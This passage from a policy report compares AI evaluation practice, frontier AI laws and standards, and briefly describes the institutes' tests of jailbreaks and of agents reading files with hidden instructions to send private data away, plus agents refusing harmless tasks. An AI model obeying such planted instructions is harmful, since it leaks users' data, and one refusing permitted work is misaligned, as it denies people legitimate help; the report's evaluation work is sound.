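Devanney, an engineer who writes about the cost of nuclear power, criticises INPO from the opposite side. He argues that large utilities control it, that it has no competitor, and that it pursues safety without considering what the extra safety costs or how much harm other sources of electricity do. He estimates that a plant pays about as much in dues as it does for liability insurance. His criticisms raise fair questions about whether INPO asks for the right things, but they also suggest that its members accept considerable costs.

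### What Fukushima showed

In March 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut off power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The plant's defences were designed for a wave of less than six metres. In 2008, staff at its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but managers put off building new defences.

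TEPCO belonged to WANO throughout. But WANO's reviews at the time concentrated on how people ran a plant, not on whether its design could survive a large flood, so a review team could have done its job properly without asking about the sea wall. After the accident, WANO began 12 projects at more than 460 reactors, which added subjects including design, severe accidents and emergency preparedness to its work. It also shortened the interval between reviews from six years to four.

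Japan's government had also relied on voluntary action, encouraging utilities to prepare for severe accidents, according to the Atomic Energy Society of Japan's *Insights Concerning the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident Vol. 2*. A parliamentary commission later called for a new regulator and closer observation of the utilities, in recommendations published by Japan's Cabinet Office. Japanese operators set up their own version of INPO in 2012.

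The accident also confirmed that one operator's failure can harm the others. Germany closed eight of its reactors within months of the accident, and every Japanese reactor was out of service by May 2012. All these companies had a strong interest in TEPCO's sea wall in 2008, but they could not act on it because they did not know about the calculation.

### Who pays, who can see it, and how fast

| | Who pays when a member departs from the rules | Who can see it | How fast |
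|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Companies that prepare a separate application, and perhaps patients who wait longer | Any company that applies | At the next application for a different format; surveys come every two or three years |
| Money laundering | Banks, businesses and households in the listed country | Assessors first, then everyone | Often several years |
| Nuclear power | The operator in higher premiums and lost standing; all operators after an accident | Reviewers, other chief executives and the insurer | About every two years in the US, up to four elsewhere |

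The people who bear the consequences of a decision are not always the people who make it. A medicines regulator that insists on its own format does not pay for the extra dossiers, and a grey-listed country's importers may suffer for the failings of its prosecutors. INPO, by contrast, reports to chief executives, who feel the pressure and can spend money to respond to it. This may be why its members accept such close inspection of their daily work.

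In the condition qF > 1, banks make the penalty F large for FATF, but q, the chance of detection, is much higher for a missing law than for a failure to prosecute. Governments therefore respond by passing the law. Detection is similarly uneven for medicines. A company notices immediately if a regulator rejects the common format, but it may need many applications to find out whether officials apply a new guideline consistently.

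FATF's process is slow even when it works. It grey-listed South Africa 39 months after its assessors finished their visit in November 2019. The country's courts and banks could still be reformed after that delay, but an AI developer would probably have replaced the model in question several times by then.

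## Checking whether AI institutes test in the same way

Members of the Network have run three joint exercises since 2024. The first, a pilot, most resembled the Basel Committee's tests of banks, because institutes tested the same model separately and compared their scores. Members have also published two texts on how to test, one of which is detailed enough for an outsider to check.

### The pilot of 2024

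In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. Their engineers met weekly, wrote down their settings and ran public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) stressed that the purpose was to compare methods, not to learn anything new about the model.

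On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples, but the scores they measured differed by 6.5 percentage points.

| | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first result | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
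| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD2.0, F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

To find out why, the institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to parsing and to the limit on output length. Tests usually cap the length in tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word. A model that reasons step by step may write several paragraphs before its answer, so a low cap can cut it off too early. The parser, the script that looks for the final number in the text, can also miss a correct answer, for example if the model writes "1,200" and the script searches for "1200".

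After the corrections, Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about six in ten of the mistakes it first recorded came from the test rather than the model. The average gap between two institutes fell from 4.3 points to 1.1.

The exercise clearly made the results converge. It is harder to know whether that convergence lasted, because Singapore corrected only one test of one model, and did so after seeing the other institutes' scores. If its faulty set-up had produced 95%, nobody would have had much reason to look for the fault.

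The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points. Their standard errors were about 0.6 and 0.5 points, so if the errors were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.6² + 0.5²), or roughly 0.8 points. The true figure is likely to be smaller, because both institutes asked the same questions and their errors were probably correlated. A gap of at least two standard errors suggests that some difference in method remained, perhaps in the worked examples.

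The disagreement on SQuAD2.0 had a different cause. This benchmark tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. Its F1 score combines precision (P), the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the correct one, with recall (R), the share of the correct answer's words that the model included:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

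If the correct answer is "River Thames" and the model writes "River Thames in London", precision is 2/4, recall is 2/2 and F1 is about 0.67. The model's answer is correct but loses a third of the marks for its two extra words, so an instruction to answer briefly can raise the score even if the model's reading comprehension is no better.

The British institute gave the model basic instructions with no examples, and Singapore's gave it basic instructions with four. The American institute asked it to reason before answering, and spent extra time refining more detailed instructions. None of them had made a mistake, so debugging could not close the 9.4-point gap between the highest and lowest scores. The institutes had varied their prompts to see how much difference it would make, so the gap doesn't show how far apart their scores would normally be.

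In a case like this, members could agree on the purpose of the test. The American score is closer to what the model can do with help, and the British score is closer to what a casual user would get. The institutes found that a range of scores across different prompts gave a fuller picture than any single score.

The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages and found that it did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. But the institute had written all its examples of step-by-step reasoning in English, which may have lowered the scores in other languages. Members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests, and they made languages the subject of the next exercise.

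### Ten languages and one institute at the controls

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the language exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). All the other members except the United States took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Singapore then ran them on two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.

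Human annotators found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreak prompts.

The institutes also wanted to know whether another language model could replace the annotators. Its labels differed from the annotators' in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but in no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. The model often accepted responses that opened with a warning and then helped with the harmful request.

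This exercise can show less about convergence than its size suggests. Most institutes used a guide Singapore had written to annotate responses Singapore had generated. They practised a common way of labelling, but the exercise could not show differences in how they would have run the test themselves. Japan and Australia did run the Japanese and Mandarin prompts separately, to check whether a slightly different computing environment affected the results.

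The exercise also showed that the same prompt can test different things in different countries. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the responses by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016, so it would not have been wrong for a model to help a Canadian user copy the poem.

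### Testing agents

The Network published its agent exercise at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States again did not take part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led tests on hacking.

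Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools for jobs such as reading files or sending money. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but required the agent to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send private data elsewhere. The average pass rate was about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other.

In the remaining cases, an agent could have failed by doing harm, by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by using a tool incorrectly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A more capable agent might therefore pass more often without being more careful.

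UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two judge models disagreed with the human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. In most languages, the models were more lenient than the humans. Two institutes could therefore publish different pass rates for identical transcripts if they used different judges.

The agent exercise gives some evidence on whether institutes act on their own lessons. Vij and colleagues had recommended testing judge models more thoroughly, and Singapore used two judges instead of one. It also kept the judges' verdicts off the annotators' main worksheet, after complaints that they could influence people. Vij and colleagues had also recommended repeated runs, but Singapore's part of the exercise again relied on a single run for each model and language. This may be because repeating every run would have given people far more text to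 annotate.

For the hacking tests, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia's institute used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weak system or breaking a code. They chose 40 hard puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. All three started with a baseline of ten attempts per puzzle and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then divided the variations among themselves.

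The choice of benchmark mattered more than anything else they varied. In the baseline runs, the stronger agent, Model E, succeeded in about 68% of attempts on Intercode but only 11% on Cybench. Doubling the token limit made almost no difference. The method of counting attempts mattered a lot, as in the invented break-in test, because Model F, the weaker agent, solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles in some attempts but not in others.

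Faults in the test environment caused some of the failures. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed Intercode attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one puzzle, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four failures in ten attempts. Agents could sometimes work around such faults, so the faults didn't cause every failure the search flagged, but the published success rates are probably too low.

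The main statistical analysis can't show how much the results depended on which institute ran the test, because it has terms for the model, the puzzle and various settings but none for the institute. Each institute also varied different settings, so an institute's own habits would be hard to separate from the effect of the settings it changed.

The published results also contradict each other on the effect of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Seah and colleagues found that higher temperatures hurt Model E and left Model F largely unaffected, but UK AISI's summary reports the reverse. Several separate analyses in the full report agree that Model E was the one affected, so the labels in the summary are probably swapped. The error is small, but someone who read only the summary would draw the wrong conclusion about both models.

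As of November 2026, the Network does not seem to have run a fourth joint exercise. The first three were a pilot that compared institutes on easy questions and two larger exercises in which members mostly divided up the work. Repeating the pilot with the same institutes, a newer model and harder questions would take fairly little work and would help show whether their methods have moved closer together.

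### Eight points of agreement

The list of consensus areas that AISI published in February 2026 is partly a record of these lessons. Beyond clear aims, open methods and estimates of uncertainty, members agreed that evaluators should:

- match the set-up to the purpose, which could be a model's best performance or its everyday performance;
- check quality, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
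- write headline findings that policymakers can understand;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Two readers could independently agree on whether a report met some of these points, such as describing each evaluation separately or including an uncertainty estimate. Singapore's scores in the pilot had no published margin of error, so including an uncertainty estimate may require at least one member to change its practice. Other points are too vague to check. For example, members agreed that evaluators should "take steps" to make results robust, which almost any step would satisfy.

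Members left five questions open: whether to start from a theory of harm, what to test first when money is short, what to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of just the model inside it. AISI reported that by July, individual institutes had published their own answers to some of these questions. France's institute advised evaluators to begin by asking which decision a test would inform and what result would change that decision. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. Such essays may help members reach an agreement, but each commits only the institute that wrote it.

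### Following the July 2026 guidance

*Best Practice*, the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is much more specific. It is written for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build, often for governments and businesses. It covers automated tests that use an existing benchmark and have software or another language model mark the answers.

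Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a new model answers graduate-level science questions. Under the guidance, she would:

1. Write down why she is testing and exactly which ability she wants to measure.
2. Choose a benchmark that measures it, and check that the questions are neither too easy nor likely to have been in the model's training data.
3. Decide how to word the prompts, how many attempts to allow and how to score the answers.
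4. Adjust the prompts and settings on one set of questions and keep a separate set for the final score.
5. Try the test on a few questions before the full run, and save the complete logs with the model version, provider, settings and code.
6. Read transcripts, especially of failures, and report the result with its uncertainty.

If a tester tries twenty prompts on the same questions and reports the best score, part of that score is luck. Using separate sets of questions for tuning and for the final result prevents this common error. As a starting point, members suggest using 2 to 5 questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result.

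This makes scores on small benchmarks less precise. If a model gets 80% of 100 questions right, its score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. If she keeps only 25 questions for the final score, the standard error doubles to 8 points. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and according to a footnote, the number of questions in the tuning set usually matters more than its share of the benchmark.

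An institute that followed this guidance would probably have found Singapore's GSM8K problem in the pilot without help, since members recommend reading failed transcripts and investigating large differences from published scores. One of the problem's two causes was the cap on output length. Members do not specifically name this cap among the settings to document, but their advice to record all relevant settings would cover it.

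The SQuAD2.0 gap would remain. Under the guidance, evaluators should always score answers the same way, but they may prompt models differently if their aims differ. All three institutes could follow this advice, document their choices and still publish 73, 78 and 83, though readers could at least see why the figures differed.

Evaluators also have to decide for themselves how many attempts and questions to use, how much reasoning to allow a model and whether to switch off its safeguards. Members mostly ask them to document or justify these choices. Members had some evidence for recommending a specific number of attempts, because the agent exercise found that uncertainty fell over the first five and then levelled off. That evidence came from two models and two benchmarks, so members may have been right not to generalise.

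The pilot's participants had suggested preregistration, or committing to a test plan before running the test. The guidance calls this best practice in its glossary but omits it from the steps, so an evaluator who skipped it could still claim to have followed the main text.

### The tests it leaves out

The guidance excludes more kinds of test than it covers. Members left out:

- tests of safeguards, including jailbreaks;
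- agents, though they note that many of the same practices apply;
- assessments that need specialist expertise;
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps a person do something such as plan a cyberattack;
- open-world evaluations, a newer approach still taking shape.

They also left out the design of new benchmarks and the interpretation of results. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, repeats these limits.

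The Network's first guidance best fits multiple-choice and short-answer tests like those used in the pilot. Of the Network's two larger exercises, the language exercise tested safeguards and the other tested agents, so most of what it learned from them falls outside this guidance.

Leaving out interpretation also matters for policy, because governments mainly want these tests to help them decide, for example, whether a 20% success rate should delay a release. That is a political question, and ten governments are more likely to agree on how to count correct answers than on when to delay a release.

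Agents will be the next subject, and probably a harder one. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on AI evaluation, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variation to the result. She thinks researchers do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. If she is right, detailed common rules for agents could commit institutes to a poor method too early.

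### An American draft and its additions

The main source for the guidance is NIST AI 800-2, the American institute's draft document on automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on it until 31 March 2026. The Network took the three principles for designing a test (comparability, realistic conditions and control of costs) from this draft. It also repeatedly refers evaluators to the draft for details, so those who want the full advice have to read an American text as well.

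NIST had already said in February that the preliminary consensus reflected much of the American institute's work, including this draft, and that the institute would continue to advocate for US interests. This partly fits Drezner's view that common rules record what powerful members have already decided. The American institute took no part in the two larger exercises, but it influenced the guidance more than any of the members that spent months translating prompts.

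The guidance also draws on British and Singaporean work. The advice to divide questions into three sets comes from the British institute, and several practical recommendations refer to a Singaporean guide for testing applications. The Network also uses the British term "capability elicitation" for what NIST calls "performance optimisation". The guidance looks more like a combination of what the three pilot institutes already did than a copy of the American draft.

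Downs and colleagues measure an agreement's depth by how far it makes members depart from what they would have done without it. The three institutes that supplied most of the material here may have had to change very little. Any real change would more likely appear in the other seven institutes, or among the private evaluators the material is meant for.

### Looking for signs of use

Canada's institute has cited the guidance in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post published by the Canadian industry department, ISED. The post goes further than the guidance by asking evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer.

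This is a member recommending the guidance, not a member using it to test a model. To see whether institutes follow it, an observer would have to read their evaluation reports. The most useful signs are practices that are easy to check:

- a separate set of questions for the final score;
- a named provider for the model and a stated number of attempts;
- a comparison between the judge model's labels and human ones;
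- an uncertainty estimate.

If the British institute published a report that contained all of these practices, it would be weak evidence, because the institute had published its advice on separate question sets before the Network did. The same report would be stronger evidence if it came from an institute that had supplied little of the material and had not followed these practices before July 2026.

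In September, two months after the guidance came out, NPR reported that external evaluators outside government still had no uniform set of rules. They also depended on the companies they assessed and faced possible conflicts of interest. Two months is a short time for guidance to spread, but better instructions for running a benchmark would not remove that dependence or those conflicts.

### Sharing code instead of advice

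Institutes can also align their methods by running the same software. The British institute's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are free programs that put questions to a model, mark the answers and keep logs. The pilot used both so that members could discuss how to make the tools work together. In the agent exercise, Singapore ran its tests on Moonshot, while the British, European and Australian testers used Inspect for the Cybench hacking puzzles. Their version of Cybench came from code written by the American institute, which did not take part in the exercise.

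In the joint exercises, shared software has probably aligned practice more than any document has. If a document tells evaluators to choose a sensible way to score answers, evaluators in different countries may choose differently. If they run the same program, they get the same scoring method unless someone changes it. This resembles the game of choosing a format. Institutes may still use different settings in their own tests at home, and they could write different prompts in the same program, which was enough to cause the SQuAD2.0 gap.

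Shared code also spreads mistakes. Every institute that ran the Intercode puzzle with the wrong file name would have recorded the same false failures, and their agreement would have made the score look reliable. In the pilot, the institutes found Singapore's error because their set-ups differed. A network could keep this advantage by using shared code for most tests and asking one member to rebuild a sample of them independently.

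Questions are harder to share than code, because a model may do well on a test only by having seen the answers in training. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the American institute and is withholding to keep them out of training data. ISED suggests that evaluators could share sensitive material with vetted recipients, and names the Network's members as suitable ones for jailbreak methods. Without such an arrangement, each institute might end up with its own secret chemistry test. If two institutes then disagreed about a model, they could not do what the pilot's engineers did with GSM8K, which was to exchange questions and logs to find out why.

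## Checking whether laws and formal standards have moved together

Testing institutes can agree on how to run a benchmark without changing any law. The European Union, South Korea and three American states now have laws for frontier AI developers, so anyone can compare them clause by clause to see whether they have moved together.

The EU's AI Act dates from 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. South Korea's AI framework act took effect in January 2026. California was the first American state to act, with its legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* followed, then the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both take effect in January 2027.

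| | EU | California | New York | Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | At least 10²⁶, with further conditions |
| Revenue test for the full duties | None | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | None |
| Safety documents | Under the Code of Practice, a framework and a report on each model, for the AI Office | A public framework and a report on each model | As in California | As in California, with the framework due from 2028 | Results of risk management, for the ministry |
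| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | No fixed number of days |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | Disclosure of any use of outside evaluators | As in California | The same disclosure, and a yearly compliance audit from 2028 | None required |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

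Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The EU's threshold is one-tenth of the one in the three state laws, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's strictest duties but none under the state laws. Exceeding the EU threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a company can contest. The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

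### A voluntary code with fines behind it

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but contains little detail on how to do so. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models provides that detail. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. Its safety chapter covers biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

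Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. About two dozen had signed by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went beyond the AI Act. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to show the Commission by other means that it complies.

This makes the Code different from the Network's guidance, which evaluators can ignore without legal consequences. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, ask providers to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of early November 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only three months, so it is too early to judge how it will use them.

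### Similar documents, different duties

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists what the state laws and parts of the AI Act have in common: risk assessments, transparency reports, governance frameworks and incident reporting. A developer could probably write one safety document and adapt it for the EU, California, New York and Illinois.

It would have more trouble with incidents. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and nobody is hurt. A company that signed the Code has to tell the AI Office within five days. In the three states, theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the company would not have to report this theft as one.

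If a developer loses control of a model and a person ends up in hospital, New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours and California within 15 days. The Code also allows up to 15 days for serious harm to health. All three states require a warning within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The outside checks required by Illinois and the EU also differ, despite their similar names. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Under the statute, the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, may have no financial interest in the company, and must describe any material failings. The company then publishes a redacted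 copy of the report. The auditor could do all this without testing a model. The EU's Code requires independent evaluators to test the model itself, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

The EU's maximum fine is far larger than California's. For a hypothetical company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the EU maximum is 3% of that, or $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, though several violations could add up. A Californian fine would rarely outweigh the profit from an early release (the condition qF > 1), but it may still matter to a company that fears the publicity of a lawsuit by the state's attorney general.

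### Where the matches came from

The three state laws match mainly because legislators copied one another. They list the same ten topics for a safety framework, in the same order. They also define catastrophic risk the same way, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Governor Gavin Newsom invited the copying when he signed California's law and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

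New York allows a rare before-and-after comparison because it had passed its own law before adopting much of California's. The original law covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives its maximum fines as $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Legislators then replaced much of the text with California's, including its revenue test, and cut both fines by 90%. The differences between the two states' laws clearly shrank, but on fines this happened because New York, which had been stricter, lowered its penalties.

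The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. California's later law allowed 15 days, but New York kept the 72-hour deadline. Illinois then used New York's phrase about learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Illinois also modeled its fines on New York's, but its whistleblower section matches California's almost word for word.

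Lawyers disagree about how much convergence this amounts to. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model emerging among the states. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's law "another unique state standard", largely because of the shorter deadline. Both descriptions are defensible, because a compliance team can reuse most of its documents but has to organise its incident reporting around the strictest state.

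New York's reasons for moving are less clear. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the changes could make it easier for large developers to comply in several states, which suggests one motive. Pressure from Washington may be another, since a White House executive order had threatened states with lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding over their AI laws. The statutes don't show how much either mattered.

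The main features shared more widely have these likely sources:

- *Safety frameworks.* The source in the United States is company practice. The California Legislature found that major developers had already made such frameworks an "industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently. The New York Legislature repeated the finding almost verbatim. The EU's Code asks for a similar document, and many of its signatories had promised one at the Seoul summit, but its drafters also consulted widely. How much they took from the companies is unclear.
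- *The threshold of 10²⁶.* President Biden's executive order on AI used this figure in October 2023, a year before the Network was launched. California's vetoed bill used it next, and it survived in state law after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. South Korea may have followed the American figure or chosen it independently.
- *Fifteen days.* California's deadline for incident reports equals the longest one in the EU's Code, and an older one in the AI Act for high-risk systems. This could be copying or coincidence.

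None of this is evidence of the Network's influence. The state laws do not mention the Network, and it published its first guidance on testing only in July 2026, the same month Illinois's governor signed the last of those laws. Officials may have brought ideas home from Network meetings, particularly to Brussels and Seoul, but the published texts would not show this. The AI Act requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it draws up codes, but that phrase could refer to the Network's work, the Seoul promises or several other texts.

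### Accepting another government's rules

All three state laws allow limited recognition of federal rules. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule on incident reports that is at least as strict as the state's own, and developers who choose to follow it will be treated as compliant with the state rule. New York has the same arrangement but also requires a copy of each report. Illinois would accept federal compliance for its whole act, provided that the federal rule also requires independent audits.

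These clauses could make the laws converge without further votes in the states, but only if the federal government issues a suitable rule. They don't extend to foreign governments, so a report to the EU's AI Office does not satisfy California's requirements.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions each year, taking account of thresholds in international standards and federal law. The legislature would still have to pass any change.

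### Members without a frontier law

Six of the Network's ten members (Australia, Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the United Kingdom) don't seem to have a binding law aimed specifically at frontier developers. Japan passed a law in 2025 to promote AI, but it sets no fines. Faveri and colleagues recount that Canada's proposed AI act lapsed when Parliament was prorogued. France falls under the EU's act, and the United States has state laws but no federal law.

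The same gap exists outside the Network. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment may have missed confidential arrangements, and its sample was not meant to represent all countries. Even so, most governments still have to decide whether to adopt any rule on incidents before they choose between 72 hours and 15 days.

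### How formal standards are made

A government without a law on frontier AI can still encourage companies to follow a formal standard. The largest producers of AI standards are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which share a committee on AI called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, and each has one vote.

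A member proposes a standard and the others vote on whether to start work. To pass the main vote, a draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. The whole process often takes about three years.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) identifies several weaknesses in this system. ISO and IEC respond to their members' proposals rather than setting their own agenda. They usually revise a standard only every five years, and they sell most of their standards, so a small institute or a university may have to pay to read them. But the committee includes many countries outside the Network, so its decisions have wider support.

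The European bodies CEN and CENELEC use a similar process, but their national members must publish every European standard they adopt and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. ISO's members don't have to adopt ISO standards.

A formal standard could also affect the American laws. The first of the ten topics in a state safety framework is how the company incorporates national and international standards. But an analysis for the California Assembly noted that an earlier version of the bill prescribed no particular standards for disclosures, and the final law names none either. A developer could apparently meet this item by explaining why it had rejected every existing standard. In Illinois, auditors have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI safety auditing is too new to have many. Whoever writes the first widely used standard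 could therefore influence what the Illinois law means in practice.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its work on AI. The organisation has to:

- adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities;
- assess risks, and the effects of its systems on people and society;
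- choose controls, and justify leaving out any on the standard's list;
- audit itself, review the results and correct problems.

An outside firm can certify that an organisation meets the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate covers the organisation's management, not the safety of a particular model. The standard specifies no compute threshold, no test for dangerous capabilities and no result that should stop a release.

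Suppose one developer delays any model that succeeds in more than 20% of attempts at the break-in test from earlier, and another delays only those above 80%. Both could hold a certificate if they have assessed the risk, recorded their reasons and followed their own procedure. The standard could therefore spread widely and make companies' paperwork more alike, even if their decisions still differed greatly. It would still be useful where a company had no procedure.

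### Europe's late standards

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre argued in 2024 that existing international standards looked mainly at risks to an organisation and its objectives, whereas the EU's AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC therefore began a separate quality management standard for the Act instead of simply adopting ISO/IEC 42001, along with standards on subjects such as risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity.

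Companies have a strong reason to want these standards. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirement unless evidence shows otherwise. Without the standard, the company has to work out for itself what a phrase such as "appropriate level of accuracy" requires.

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, a deadline CEN and CENELEC missed. The experts had started about a year before the Act's text was final, and they had to reach consensus across many countries on a new subject. The draft on quality management went out for public comment only at the end of October 2025. That month, the two bodies decided to speed up the most delayed drafts, partly by letting those drafts skip a final vote if the earlier vote went well,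 and aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

The delay in the standards also delayed the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the duties that depended on the standards, until December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk systems. Opponents of the Act had wanted a postponement for other reasons, so the missing standards were not the only cause.

These standards cover high-risk uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, rather than frontier models themselves. For frontier models, the Act lets companies rely on the Code of Practice until a European standard exists. Europe's formal standards therefore offer the least on frontier models, the Network's main concern.

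### What the institutes contribute

AI safety institutes have no votes of their own in ISO or CEN. National standards bodies vote, although an institute's staff can join their committees as experts. In 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* described the institutes' engagement in standard-setting as fairly limited. It also compared three groups that could write safety standards together:

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise |
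|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded governments from the Seoul summit | High | Low | High |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul group | Medium | Medium | High |
| The wide membership of SC 42 | Low | High | Low |

These ratings are judgements, but they suggest that a small group could work out a method quickly and SC 42 could later turn it into a standard with broader support. The Network resembles such a group, and the guidance it completed in July 2026 could be a starting point. No proposal to turn that guidance into an ISO standard seems to be public.

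In 2025 NIST, acting on its own, started writing "zero drafts", early texts on subjects such as AI testing that it intends to offer to standards bodies so that their experts have something to start from. Britain has gone further on security. Its government published a code of practice on the cyber security of AI in January 2025, and a few months later ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published a technical specification based on it. This shows that a national text can reach a formal body quickly, at least on a subject with a long tradition of standards, which tests for dangerous capabilities lack.

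### Britain and Canada try it as a pair

Two members can also start without the other eight. On 13 October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced that the countries would collaborate on "interoperable standards to enable recognition and broad uptake" of suitable security practices and identify priorities for future work on common international standards. The agreement renews their May 2024 partnership.

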